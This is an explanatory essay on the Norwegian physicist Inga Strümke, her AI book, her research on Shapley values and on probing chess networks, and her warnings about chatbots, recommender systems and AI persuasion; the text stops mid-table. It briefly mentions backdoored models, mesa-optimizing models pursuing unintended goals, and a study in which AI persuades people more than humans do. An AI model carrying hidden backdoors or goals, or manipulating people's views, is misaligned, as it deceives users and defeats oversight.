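# Inga Strümke's "Maskiner som tenker" and her warnings about AI in Norway

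## The physicist and her book

Inga Strümke (born 1989) is a Norwegian physicist who studies artificial intelligence (AI) at NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology in Trondheim. Her 2023 book *Maskiner som tenker* ("Machines That Think") explains to general readers how AI works and the risks of using it. It topped Norway's non-fiction list for about four months and made her one of the country's best-known voices on the subject. She is an associate professor at the Norwegian Open AI Lab, an NTNU research group with no link to the company OpenAI. She researches explainable AI, which covers methods for finding out what a trained model has learned and what its outputs depend on. In October 2026, the union confederation Akademikerne gave her its 200,000-kroner prize for making knowledge about AI available to ordinary people and for her criticism of the technology's power (Rognsvåg,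 2026, *KI-forsker Inga Strümke får Akademikerprisen*).

### From particle physics to AI

Strümke took a master's degree in theoretical physics at NTNU in 2012 and has worked in IT security and petrophysics (the physics of rocks, mostly for the oil industry). She finished a doctorate in particle physics in May 2019, according to her speaker biography in Oslo Big Data Day's *AI and ethics*. NTNU's list of her publications, *Inga Strumke*, has the thesis, "Parameter Scans and Machine Learning for beyond Standard Model Physics", under the University of Bergen.

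The Standard Model is the theory of the known elementary particles. Theories that go beyond it predict more particles and contain constants whose values are unknown, so physicists have to try huge numbers of combinations and discard those that conflict with measurements. Machine learning can help with that search and with analysing the data. In a 2018 paper with Anders Kvellestad and Steffen Mæland, Strümke used a neural network to estimate the mixture of signals from heavy Higgs particles of nearly equal mass. Her talks from this period dealt with the uncertainty of such outputs, such as what justifies reading a model's output of 0.8 as an 80 percent chance. She raises a version of that question on the first pages of her book.

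After her doctorate she became a manager at the consultancy PwC, where she worked on machine learning and the responsible use of AI. By 2021 she was at Simula, a research institute in Oslo, and from there she went to NTNU. In 2021 and 2022 she wrote popular science pieces for the weekly *Morgenbladet* about fusion energy, black holes, and the AI system that a Google engineer had come to believe was conscious.

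### Machine learning with a blindfold on

Machine learning means adjusting a program's numbers by trial on data until it meets a stated goal well, instead of writing its rules by hand. In her lecture slides *Kunstig intelligens, maskinlæring og andre problemer*, Strümke (2021) says this requires data, computing power and a goal. She compares it to running around the Himalayas blindfolded, trying to find the highest point.

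The image is more exact than it looks. The adjustable numbers, or parameters, are the runner's position on the map, and the height of the ground is how well the program meets its goal with those numbers. Blindfolded, the runner cannot see the range and can only feel which way the ground slopes underfoot. So the program measures the slope and takes a small step uphill, many times over:

new parameters = old parameters + step size × slope

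(Programmers usually turn the landscape upside down and talk of minimising an error, which is equivalent.) The run ends where every small step leads down. That spot may be Everest, Annapurna or a modest hill near the starting point, and the runner cannot tell which. Strümke's slide ends with the words "Finds a peak!" (translated), and that peak need not be the highest. Two runs from different starting points can end with different parameters, and both may work.

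The map in the image has two coordinates, while GPT-3, the newest large model when she gave the talk, had 175 billion, one for each of its parameters. GPT-3 is a neural network, a program that takes in data as numbers and passes them through many layers of simple calculations to produce a result, also in numbers. Each layer has its own parameters.

People choose the data and the goal used to train a model, and the model may meet that goal in a way they did not intend. Strümke's example in the book is an image classifier that mistook a husky for a wolf because most of the wolf photographs it had learned from had snow in the background. The classifier had done well by the stated measure, but it had done so by detecting snow. Strümke also discussed the case in an interview about the English edition with ASUG, an association of companies that use SAP's business software.

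A language model is a neural network trained on text. It takes in a passage and gives each possible next word (or piece of a word) a probability. After "The capital of Norway is", for example, "Oslo" might get 0.95, and thousands of other words would share the rest. The program draws a word from those probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. Training adjusts the network to raise the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the word that actually came next. This rewards truth only indirectly, because people often write true things. Developers then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers and on problems where a program can check the result, such as mathematics and code, and this later training does reward right answers.

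### Six months of evenings

The book was the publisher's idea, according to Strümke's preface to the 2024 German edition. In June 2022, Joakim Botten of the Oslo publisher Kagge sent her a short email asking whether she would write about AI, a niche he thought might interest a few Norwegians. She wrote for two to three hours every evening, with publication planned for autumn 2023. The German edition also has a foreword by Hans Petter Dalen, IBM's head of AI for Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

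In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which had a million users after five days. Journalists began to call, and within a month a group of Norwegian teachers had written to members of parliament about their worries. Strümke phoned Botten from a bus and told him the book had to come out in the spring. She delivered the draft in January 2023 and Kagge published it in April. The Norwegian SciTech News profile *The danger of AI is that it's so good* gives the same timetable of six months of writing followed by three months of back-and-forth with the publisher.

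Most of the writing time therefore came before ChatGPT existed. That helps explain why a book that so many people bought in the first year of chatbots has so little about them. In the English edition, the section on ChatGPT and the worried teachers takes up five of the 255 pages.

### What she argues in it

Strümke opens with the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018 when a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car hit her. The car did not brake. Rafaela Vasquez, who was in the driver's seat to take over if the computer failed, was looking down. Prosecutors charged Vasquez but not Uber.

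Strümke writes that the computer detected Herzberg but classed her as something a car need not stop for, such as a plastic bag. She thinks "the computer made a mistake" is too easy an explanation and hides who is responsible. A classifier outputs a number, not a label such as "person" or "plastic bag", and engineers decide how high that number must be before the car brakes. A low threshold makes the car stop for litter, but with a high one it will some day fail to stop for a person. Someone either weighed these errors against each other or neglected to. She argues that when a computer treats groups unfairly, this too results from choices people made, or did not make, when they collected the data and fed them in.

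This argument is hard to fault for thresholds. It is weaker for the score that the car compares with the threshold, because no engineer chose that score. It came from parameters that were found by a search and that nobody can interpret directly. The engineers are still responsible for putting such a system on the road, but they may be unable to explain why it gave Herzberg the score it did, which is the problem Strümke studies.

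The rest of the book has eight chapters in three parts, according to SAP Press' *Table of Contents* for the English edition. The first part (80 pages) covers history and method. Chapter 1 runs from early algorithms through Gödel, Turing and von Neumann to chess computers. In it Strümke writes that "machines defeat us because we ask them to," a line ASUG quoted back to her. She adds that researchers like herself are the ones working to build machines that surpass people. Chapter 2 contrasts symbolic AI, in which programmers write the rules, with neural networks. It also covers the ELIZA effect, people's tendency to believe that a simple chatbot understands them. Chapter 3 is about data, including biased samples and the "long, problematic tails" of rare cases that a dataset hardly contains.

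The second part is the longest, at 124 pages. Chapter 4 covers image recognition, including the husky example, then privacy and the right to an explanation. Chapter 5, "Is Anybody Home?", covers chatbots, consciousness and machine-made art. Chapter 6 covers ethics, the AI Act (the European Union's 2024 regulation, which sets duties according to how risky a use is) and AI development as a collective action problem, in which each party does what is sensible for itself but all end up worse off.

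Chapter 7 is about attacks on models: images that fool a classifier, hidden back doors, and what mathematicians call the curse of dimensionality. Because of the last of these, Strümke rejects organisations' assumption that they can test their way to safety. "I think it's literally impossible," she told ASUG. If a system has 3 inputs and each can take 10 values, there are 1,000 cases and an engineer can try them all. With 20 inputs there are 10²⁰ cases, and even a small photograph has thousands of inputs, so any test covers a tiny fraction of what the system may meet. She is right that testing can't guarantee safety, but it can still give a useful estimate of how often a system fails on cases like the ones tested, which is how people approve drugs and aircraft too.

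Only the last 36 pages, titled "Superintelligence and Other Speculation", are about the future. About 14 of them cover artificial general intelligence, superintelligence and mesa-optimization. Mesa-optimization occurs when training produces a model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, which may differ from the one its developers trained it on. Readers have taken different things from this material. Dalen praised Strümke for explaining the risks without describing a possible end of the world, while the jury of the Brage Prize, Norway's best-known book award, began its citation by asking whether the fourth industrial revolution would improve us or wipe us out. Strümke advised ASUG to plan as if machines will outperform people at every task, and then to ask whether machines should do those tasks and what would happen if they did.

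### Sales, prizes and reviews

The jury's citation appears in Kagge Forlag's *Inga Strümke og Anne Sverdrup-Thygeson nominert til Brageprisen*, a press release from autumn 2023. By then the book had spent more than half a year on the booksellers' bestseller list, including 16 weeks in first place, and Kagge had printed 38,000 copies. Strümke's preface gives higher figures: 17 weeks in a row at the top and about 60,000 copies sold by the end of 2023. NORLA (2023), the agency that promotes Norwegian literature abroad, lists the book as that year's Brage winner in non-fiction for adults. The win makes it plausible that Kagge printed another 20,000 or more copies before Christmas, in which case both sets of figures could be right. All 169 members of the Norwegian parliament received a copy as a summer present. In spring 2024 the book passed a full year on the bestseller list.

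Swedish, Danish, Japanese and German editions followed. Lena Vatne Bjørlo translated the English edition, according to SAP Press' *Machines That Think*. NetGalley's *Machines That Think* (2026) gives its publication date as 28 January 2026, while German bookseller Autorenwelt's *Machines That Think* (2026) gives 5 April. Its subtitle, "How Artificial Intelligence Works and What It Means for Us", replaced the original one about the secrets of algorithms and the road to AI. The publisher's announcement, Newswire's *Award-Winning European Bestseller Machines That Think by Inga Strümke*, puts sales across Europe at more than 75,000. Given Strümke's figure for 2023, Norwegians bought most of those copies.

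Norwegian newspapers rate books on a scale of one to six. Strümke's publisher, Kagge, could quote a six from Fartein Horgar in *Adresseavisen* and fives from Oda Faremo Lindholm in *VG* and Andreas Wiese in *Dagbladet*. Wiese thought that Strümke explained AI from the basics without the simplifications other people rely on. Publishers choose which reviews to quote, but Strümke also remembers every review as positive. The Swedish library service called the book very well balanced and among the best of its kind, in an assessment that appears in Akademibokhandeln's *Maskiner som tänker* (2023).

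The surgeon Erik Fosse reviewed the book for a medical history journal. In *Superkrefter til glede og besvær*, Fosse (2024) found it easy to read and useful well beyond the health service, because a reader who knows how AI is built can more easily judge what it can and cannot do. Even after reading it, though, he describes generative AI as a machine that keeps learning from the answers it picks up, whereas the parameters of a system like ChatGPT normally stay fixed while people use it.

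Criticism of the book is scarce and very mild for a work on a contested technology. Reviewers wrote mostly about how well Strümke explains things and much less about whether she is right. An anonymous NetGalley reader gave the English edition 3.75 out of 5, got "a little lost" in the technical passages and wanted more varied real-world examples, but thought the chapters on ethics were the best part.

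### Do the machines think?

The sharper objections are to the vocabulary. In a 2023 essay in *Aftenposten*, the writer Bjørn Stærk called AI "an old field with a misleading name" (translated), because "intelligence" hints at a promise that had never come close to being fulfilled. Nord universitet's *Viktigheten av presisjon i KI-debatten* (2026), a blog post by a lecturer in technology subjects, builds on Stærk's remark and objects to the verbs used about AI as well. The lecturer argues that chatbots are statistical text generators that put words together from patterns in large datasets, and that writing that they "understand", "think" or "want" confuses more than it clarifies. The practical harm is a gap in responsibility, since there seems to be less reason to hold OpenAI to account for its product if the computer has begun to think and act for itself.

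That is very close to Strümke's argument about the Uber car, and the lecturer quotes her in support. She said in 2025 that language models are "made to write good sentences, not to investigate reality" (translated).

Strümke treats the book's title as a question and traces it to Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed replacing "can machines think?" with a game in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation. She told ASUG that Turing knew the game was an imperfect stand-in and used it to force the discussion past empty metaphysics. Many people nonetheless read it as a definition of thinking. Machines now pass it in many settings, and she would like to ask Turing what test he would propose next. She holds that fluent language is "neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding", and that the most common mistake about current systems is to credit them with a stable, unified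 understanding of the world.

The book is less guarded than the interview. Two headings in chapter 4 are "Machines That Almost Understand What They're Looking At" and "Machines That Understand More Than We Do". The Brage jury, presumably careful readers, concluded that to be able to act "we must know how the machines think" (translated), without putting "think" in quotation marks. The German publisher dropped "machines that think" from the title and called the book *Künstliche Intelligenz*. So the critics have a fair point about how such a title affects readers.

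They are less convincing about what the machines can do. The Nord lecturer also approvingly quotes a 2024 description of language models as sophisticated memorization machines. In July 2026 Strümke told Trong-Johansen (2026), in *Inga Strümke*, that AI agents are far better than most master's students. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, running code or searching for information and using the results to decide on its next step. This gives agents a limited way to investigate reality, so her line from 2025 no longer fits them well.

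In her speech at the prize ceremony, which Akademikerne's *Inga Strümke* reproduces, Strümke said that OpenAI had released 700 AI-generated manuscripts on 6 October, with proofs and solutions for some of the oldest and hardest problems in mathematics and theoretical physics. She mentioned the argument over how much the manuscripts owed to earlier mathematicians, then asked what she considered the larger question: what if the models can "understand something new about reality" (translated)?

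Memorisation cannot explain a proof that nobody had written down. Strümke's point about fluent language does not explain it either, because a proof must also be correct, and other people can check it. If "think" means working through a series of steps to a correct answer that was not known before, some machines in 2026 think.

If it means having the kind of stable picture of the world that she says current systems lack, the proofs don't settle the question. A model can produce the same correct output through very different processes. The wolf classifier, for example, also gave right answers as long as the photographs had the usual backgrounds. To find out which process a model is using, a researcher has to vary the inputs systematically or examine what happens between input and output. Whether there is any experience behind the answers is a separate question, and a theorem is not evidence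 either way.

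## What explanations of AI models can show

In *Explaining AI*, the slides of a 2021 talk, Strümke compares a trained model to a mystery box that fell from the sky. Information goes in and predictions come out. A scientist can study the box from outside, by changing what goes in, or open it and look inside. She and two colleagues criticised the most popular method for studying models from outside, and with Patrik Hammersborg, then a student at NTNU, she has looked inside neural networks that play chess.

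### Why the numbers don't explain themselves

Anyone who has the model can read every parameter. In a simple model, that is enough to understand how it works. If a formula sets the price of a flat at 500,000 kroner plus 40,000 per square metre, each number has a meaning on its own.

A single number in a neural network means nothing until the reader knows the other numbers, and there may be billions of them. Suppose one neuron multiplies its input by 2 and the next layer multiplies the result by 3. If the 2 is changed to 200 and the 3 to 0.03, the network gives the same output as before for every input. In her slides, Strümke tells researchers to accept that human intuition "won't cut it" for complex models.

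According to the same slides, researchers want to know "Which part of the world has my model understood?" The wording is "which part" because a model may be very accurate where its developers tested it and still have learned only a fragment of what they hoped for, as the wolf classifier learned to detect snow.

In *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2022) point to the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Under this theorem, processing data cannot add information that the data did not contain. Any information a model holds about the world therefore came from its data, and the remaining question is how much of it the model kept and in what form.

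The theorem does not prevent a model from telling people things they did not know. The rules of chess determine which positions are winning, but nobody can identify those positions just by reading the rules. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, played an estimated 44 million games against itself to reach its full strength. A mathematical proof also adds nothing to its axioms in the theorem's sense, but people can still learn from it. In the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Intelligence explained*, Strümke lists discovering new knowledge as a reason to want explainable AI, along with human control and compliance with the law.

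### The Shapley value

In her slides, Strümke uses a shared taxi to introduce the best-known method of poking. At 1 krone per kilometre, three passengers should pay 1, 3 and 6 kroner. Those fares would be right if the passengers lived 3, 7 and 10 km down the same road. All three share the cost of the first 3 km, paying 1 krone each. Two share the next 4 km, paying 2 kroner each, and the last passenger pays 3 kroner for the final 3 km.

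Lloyd Shapley published the general rule in 1953. Let *v*(S) be the value that a group S of players achieves together, and let *d* be the number of players. The Shapley value of player *a* is

φ(a) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S and a) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S that does not include *a*, and |S| is the size of the group. In words: let the players arrive one at a time, write down how much *a* adds on arrival, and average this over all possible orders.

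In machine learning, the players are features, the inputs a model uses, such as a patient's age. SHAP, a widely used method, defines *v* as the model's output for one patient when only the features in S are known. It fills in the remaining features with values from other patients and averages the results, which means running the model on some unrealistic cases, such as pregnant 80-year-olds. A related method, SAGE, divides the model's accuracy among the features instead of its output.

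Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies four axioms, which Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, set out as follows:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of all the players together, minus the value of having none.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
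- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any group gets zero.
- Linearity: if two games are added together, each player's shares are added too, and if a game's values are doubled, so are the shares.

The axioms do not determine what *v* should be. The original version of SHAP took the relationships between features into account when filling in missing ones, but the common software packages now do not. The two versions can give different numbers for the same patient, even though both satisfy all four axioms.

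### A fair share is not a good choice

Many people also use Shapley values for feature selection, ranking the features by their values and keeping the few at the top. In *Shapley Values for Feature Selection*, Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021) dispute that this is sound. They accept the uniqueness proof but use toy examples to show that the axioms can make Shapley values a poor guide to which features to keep.

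Here is an illustration with made-up numbers. Features A and B carry the same signal, and C carries a different one.

| Features the model has | Accuracy gained |
| --- | --- |
| A, B, or A and B | 0.6 |
| C | 0.4 |
| A and C, B and C, or all three | 0.9 |

Three features can be ordered in six ways. C comes first in two of these orders and adds 0.4. In the other four, A or B comes before it and C adds 0.3. C's Shapley value is therefore (2 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.3) / 6 = 0.333. A adds 0.6 in the two orders where it comes first, 0.5 in the one where only C precedes it, and nothing in the three where B precedes it. A's Shapley value is therefore (2 × 0.6 + 0.5) / 6 = 0.283, and B's is the same.

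The ranking puts C first. Someone who can use only one feature and follows the ranking gets 0.4, when A alone would have given 0.6. The ranking works well for choosing two features, since C plus either of the others gives 0.9.

Deleting B changes the values to 0.55 for A and 0.35 for C, so A ranks first again. A, the best feature, had fallen below C because B was a redundant copy of it. This violates no axiom. Symmetry gives A and B equal shares and efficiency fixes the total at 0.9, so the two must split credit that either could have received alone. That is a reasonable way to share a prize, but someone choosing features wants to know which set works best, and none of the axioms addresses that.

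Others have criticized the axioms more broadly. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) includes a case where every feature gets the same share whatever its value. This can happen when a model multiplies its features. If two independent features both average zero and their values are 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5. *Feature Importance* (2023) adds that there is no obvious reason for importance to be additive when features interact, and that nobody can say what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. According to *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025), Shapley values can also be positive for variables irrelevant to the outcome, which undermines their use in scientific discovery.

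People still use SHAP despite this. In October 2026 Whitehouse and colleagues called it "an essential tool" and named feature selection among its uses. They worked out how to put confidence intervals on average SHAP scores, which users had lacked. This is useful, but it doesn't answer the objection by Fryer and his co-authors, because in the example above more precision would only make people surer that C scores 0.333.

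### When an irrelevant feature gets a score

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) argue in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* that Shapley values can mislead even about a single decision by a tiny model that anyone can read.

One of their examples is a rule with three yes/no inputs, which can be illustrated with a program that decides on bank loans. The program approves an applicant who has a job if her income is high enough, and an applicant without a job if her savings are high enough. It therefore turns down an applicant with a job, a low income and large savings.

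Her job and low income together guarantee the refusal, whatever her savings. Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one set of features that guarantees the outcome but would no longer do so if any feature were removed. Job and income form the only such set here, so her savings are irrelevant.

If all eight combinations of inputs are equally likely, the Shapley values are −0.375 for income, −0.25 for the job and +0.125 for savings. They add up to −0.5 because the average approval rate is 0.5 and this applicant got 0. Savings get a score because the formula averages over different orders of considering the inputs, including those where savings come before the job. If all we know is that an applicant has savings, the chance of approval rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

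Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) give a worse case in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, a truth table with four features where, for one input, a relevant feature gets exactly 0 and the irrelevant one gets 0.083. They prove that functions with such defects exist for any number of features above two or three. The proof does not show how often models trained on real data behave this way, and the examples assume yes/no inputs with every combination equally likely. The earlier paper's more practical finding is that, on models small enough for an exact calculation, SHAP's approximate ranking of the features almost never matched the ranking by exact Shapley values.

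*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds to the defence that relevance and Shapley values measure different things and so need not agree. It replies that earlier work had promised users that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" would get a score of zero. It would "mystify" these critics of Shapley values if the scores had any meaning that did not mislead decision-makers.

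The defence is right about the mathematics. The null player axiom assigns zero only to a feature that adds nothing to *any* group, and savings do add something when the job is unknown. Savings also matter in similar cases. If this applicant lost her job, her savings would get her the loan, which may be useful to an engineer who wants a rough picture of the program. But the critics are right that the applicant will read +0.125 as "your savings counted in your favour", when the program never checked them.

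### Looking inside chess programs

Testing a model through its inputs and outputs doesn't show what happens in between. Chess is a good place to look, because players have names for what matters on the board and a program can check many of these concepts automatically. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports a search for such human concepts inside AlphaZero. Few others could repeat the search, since AlphaZero is not public and training a comparable model takes enormous computing power, so Hammersborg and Strümke used a smaller board.

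The test works as follows. Take a concept that a program can label, such as being in check. Run many positions through the network and record the activations, meaning the numbers that one layer passes on to the next. Then fit a probe, a simple formula that turns a weighted sum of those activations into a number between 0 and 1:

probe = σ(w · activations + b)

Here σ is the function that squeezes the sum into that range. Fitting adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until the probe outputs a value near 1 for positions with the concept and near 0 for the rest. A penalty on large weights keeps the probe simple, which limits its ability to compute the concept itself. The score is 2 × accuracy − 1, measured on positions that the researchers held back from fitting. Guessing therefore scores 0, and 90 percent accuracy scores 0.8.

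Hammersborg and Strümke trained one network on a board of 4 by 5 squares and another on 6 by 6. Both started with random parameters and learned by playing against themselves, for 25,000 games on the small board and 200,000 on the larger one. The researchers then used probes to test for four concepts: having more material than the opponent, threatening the opponent's queen, having a checkmate available and being in check. For each concept they used 250,000 positions with it and 250,000 without, and held back a fifth. As a control, they gave positions random labels, and the probes scored about 0.

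On the small board, material came first. The threat to the queen followed after about 30 of the 100 rounds of training and checkmate after about 50. This order makes sense, because a beginner who moves almost at random wins more often with more pieces. Two other results are harder to square with the idea that a probe finds what a network has understood:

- The small network only ever represented being in check weakly, although it learned to play optimally.
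- In the larger network, the probes found material and checkmate at the very start of training.

Hammersborg and Strümke attribute the second result to the larger network's size and its skip connections, which carry information past a layer unchanged. This explanation is probably right. A network with random parameters has not understood checkmate, however, so a high score means only that the information is there in a simple form. To credit training with putting it there, a researcher has to compare the score with the untrained network's, as these charts allow.

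Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) next studied the full board in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, using Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program in AlphaZero's style that volunteers train on their own computers. They tested eight concepts and a random control at 12 stages of training. Check came first this time, followed by threats to either queen, and concepts about pawns showed up more strongly in the earlier layers. They found a "striking similarity" to the AlphaZero results but did not quantify it. The replication is valuable because the most famous models in the field are private.

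The same paper has a second method, which is meant to show exactly which pieces a network uses. An extra network hides pieces before the chess network receives the board, and training penalises it for every piece it lets through. This guarantees that the chess network has not seen the hidden pieces. But in a puzzle with mate in one move, the king about to be mated got a low importance, probably because kings often stand on that square next to that rook, so the network could infer where the king was. When the researchers moved the king to an unusual square, its importance went up. A chess player would therefore be wrong to conclude from the picture that the king hardly matters. The guarantee also covers only a copy that Hammersborg and Strümke trained to imitate Leela's moves, because training the full program together with the extra network would have cost too much.

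A probe can also succeed for a reason other than the one its label suggests. In *Concept backpropagation*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) search for the smallest change to an input that raises a probe's score. They tried this on a model of Californian house prices with a probe for bedrooms per person. In three of five examples, the search also raised the total number of rooms, and in two of those it raised rooms by far more than bedrooms. The model had not kept the two separate, and the probe's score alone would not have shown this.

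A network may represent a concept clearly without using it to choose moves. Both of the networks on small boards represented material, but Hammersborg and Strümke say they cannot guarantee that the networks used it as people do, to judge who is winning. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) starts from the moves instead, measuring which concepts a network's preferred moves tend to increase. Its main finding, given in the subtitle, is that "learned priors override look-ahead", meaning that habits from training can override what the network calculates about coming moves. A probe could therefore detect look-ahead in a network that then plays a different move from the one its look-ahead favours.

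### From chess to language models

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) uses a network closer to today's chatbots. It is a transformer, like most language models, with 270 million parameters, and it reads each position as a line of text. It plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level but struggles at Chess960, where the pieces start on shuffled squares. The paper assumes that a model which truly understands a concept must have a direction in its activations that separates positions with the concept from those without it. That may be true, but finding such a direction doesn't show that the model understands the concept, since the untrained network also had one for checkmate.

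The activations for a single position in that network are about 1.5 million numbers, and the network is small next to a large language model. Hammersborg and Strümke's test works on any layered network, so researchers can use it on language models too. Labelling the examples is harder there, because no code can check whether a paragraph is honest in the way a few lines can check whether a king is in check. A probe can also only find concepts that somebody thought to label, so finding one is far from listing everything the model has learned. Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German AI network, writes in its introduction to an undated interview with the explainability researcher Wojciech Samek that it "remains largely unclear" what large language models learn and what their individual neurons do.

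### Which question the explanation answers

NTNU attributes much of the wider interest in explainable AI to the AI Act's requirement that high-risk systems be explainable. That requirement is incomplete until someone specifies what question the explanation should answer. Strümke's slides distinguish three audiences: researchers want to know what the model has learned, managers need to judge risk and defend decisions, and customers want to know how they can affect the outcome but don't care about the model itself.

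The woman who was refused a loan is such a customer. It would help her to know that a higher income would have got her the loan. If the bank sends her the three Shapley values instead, she may try to save more. The bank would then have met a demand for an explanation with correct numbers, but without helping her.

In a passage from her book that the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority reprints, Strümke compares giving a simple explanation of a complicated model to drawing a cube as a square. A simple explanation has to leave something out, and somebody has to decide what. When the bank decides, it can pick the explanation that causes it the least trouble. Strümke warns in her slides that "a convincing story and the truth are not necessarily the same thing".

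Developers can avoid this problem for some decisions. The slides cite a paper whose title tells developers to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use models that people can read. The loan rule is such a model, and the bank could print it on the application form. Nobody can do that with a language model, so if the bank used one to turn the woman down, a person with the power to reverse the decision would probably help her more than any list of scores.

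## What she warns about

### A language model, not an information model

A bank that explains its decisions through a chatbot must also consider whether the answers are true. Strümke told the newspaper *VG* that ChatGPT is "a language model, not an information model" (translated), and that it can give different answers when a question is reworded. Ruud (2026) quotes her in *Strümke har rett om språkmodellen, men overdriver* and argues that she exaggerates.

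Strümke argues that a fluent answer from a language model doesn't show that the model has looked anything up, because it learned mainly from what people tend to write. People who need facts should therefore check them elsewhere, she argues.

In August 2026 she defended a stronger version at Arendalsuka, the yearly gathering where Norwegian politicians, businesses and organisations debate in public. John Markus Lervik, founder of the industrial software company Cognite, said that companies can build controlled systems on their own data and automate work without the uncertainty of an open chatbot. Strümke objected that companies do not get rid of the probabilistic system that way. "Yes, you do," Lervik replied (translated). He said the language model would organise the work while the answers came from the company's controlled data.

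Ruud thinks Strümke is right about the model and Lervik more right about the systems that companies use. Ruud runs an AI company, PowerAI, and Lervik founded a software firm, so neither is neutral, but Ruud's example can be judged on its merits. In it, an employee asks how much the customer Hansen owes. The model should recognise the request and start a lookup in the accounting system, which returns 143,762 kroner, rather than make up a number. The model can word its answer differently each time, as long as it gives the balance from the system.

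This shows that a program can copy a figure from the accounts to the screen without sampling from probabilities, but the figure may still not answer the question. Hansen is one of the most common surnames in Norway, and if the model picks the wrong Hansen, the employee gets an exact copy of somebody else's balance. Ruud concedes most of this, acknowledging that the search can find the wrong document and that the model can misread the right one. Strümke is therefore right that the uncertainty remains, though Lervik and Ruud are right that a company can move it to a step where fixed rules catch many of the errors, for instance by asking for a customer number.

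How much this helps depends on the length of the task. If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time and the errors are independent, an automated process with 20 steps succeeds about 82 percent of the time (0.99²⁰). If fixed rules catch nine errors out of ten, the figure rises to about 98 percent, which may be good enough for sorting mail but not for paying out loans.

"Probabilistic" is also not quite the right word for the problem. A developer can remove the randomness by making a model always pick the most probable word, and the model may then repeat the same mistake each time. Her *VG* line is better because it refers to what the model learned from.

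Ruud accuses her of arguing for an unnecessary fear of using AI, but nothing he quotes from the debate shows her doing so. In 2024 she told Norwegian SciTech News that she couldn't think of a single field where AI wouldn't be useful.

### "Worse than coercion"

In the same 2024 interview, she called the recommendation systems behind TikTok and YouTube "worse than coercion" because they know people so well "that you simply can't resist". Nearly everyone has clicked the button that lets a service collect their data, which makes the collection legal. The service learns what holds each person's attention and shows them more of it, until they have watched for much longer than they meant to.

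In *Against Algorithmic Exploitation of Human Vulnerabilities*, Strümke, Slavkovik and Stachl (2023) make a narrower, more testable argument. They call a person vulnerable if a lasting trait or a passing state makes it "particularly difficult for them to make autonomous choices" with the consequences in mind. Their main example is depression. Their other examples pair low impulse control with in-game purchases, extreme mistrust with conspiracy theories, and the risk-taking of bipolar disorder with online gambling.

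Their central claim is that a system can exploit such a condition without anyone intending it. In an example with made-up numbers, a service shows each user whichever video it expects them to watch longest. Most users watch cooking videos for 10 minutes and videos about hopelessness for 2, but a depressed user watches cooking videos for 4 minutes and videos about hopelessness for 12. The service therefore shows most people cooking videos and shows her videos about hopelessness, which may make her worse. This can happen without anyone at the company knowing that she is depressed. Deleting her diagnosis from the data would not prevent it, because her viewing times contain much the same information.

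Strümke and her co-authors cite a leaked Facebook document, which the press reported in 2017, about identifying users as young as 14 who felt "worthless" or "a failure". According to the document, Facebook was also interested in helping advertisers reach young people when they wanted to look good or lose weight.

The paper asks for methods that can answer three questions about a model:

- Do its data contain enough information to reveal a given vulnerability?
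- Does it treat vulnerable people differently from others?
- Has it formed an internal representation of the vulnerability?

Probes like those Strümke used on chess networks could help with the last of these, but here too a successful probe wouldn't show that the system uses the information. Training a probe also requires examples from people whose condition is known, so an auditor would have to collect very sensitive data to find out whether a company is misusing such data. Comparing what the service shows to depressed users with what it shows to others would detect the harm more directly.

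The weak point in this warning is the evidence of harm. Strümke and her co-authors say they do not aim to separate cause from effect in the link between mental states and compulsive behaviour. A depressed person may seek out sad videos anyway, and some may find them comforting. The researchers also note that models for detecting mental illness from online behaviour tend to do badly outside the data they were built on. But a recommendation system doesn't need a correct diagnosis to predict what will keep someone watching.

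"Worse than coercion" is a stronger claim than the paper makes. A coerced person has lost a choice and usually knows it, while someone on TikTok can put the phone down but may never notice there was anything to resist. This makes the harm harder to detect and complain about, which is a good reason to worry, but not worse than coercion. The interview also refers to everyone, but the paper's definition is only useful if some people are more vulnerable than others.

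### Democracy without friction

In her speech at the Akademikerprisen ceremony on 22 October 2026, which Akademikerne published, Strümke said that democracy has relied on friction, meaning that some actions take time, skill or labour. It has also relied on the assumption that people have roughly the same picture of the world and take part in one public debate. She said that personalised content now lets everyone live with the description of reality they like best, and that language models persuade people better than humans do. She concluded that assumptions that never had to be stated in a democracy no longer hold.

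The best evidence on persuasion supports her. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people in Britain rate a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it in writing with an AI model or a human, and rate it again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic. The table shows how many points further people shifted than the control group did, and how much further the AI models moved them than the humans did.

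| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

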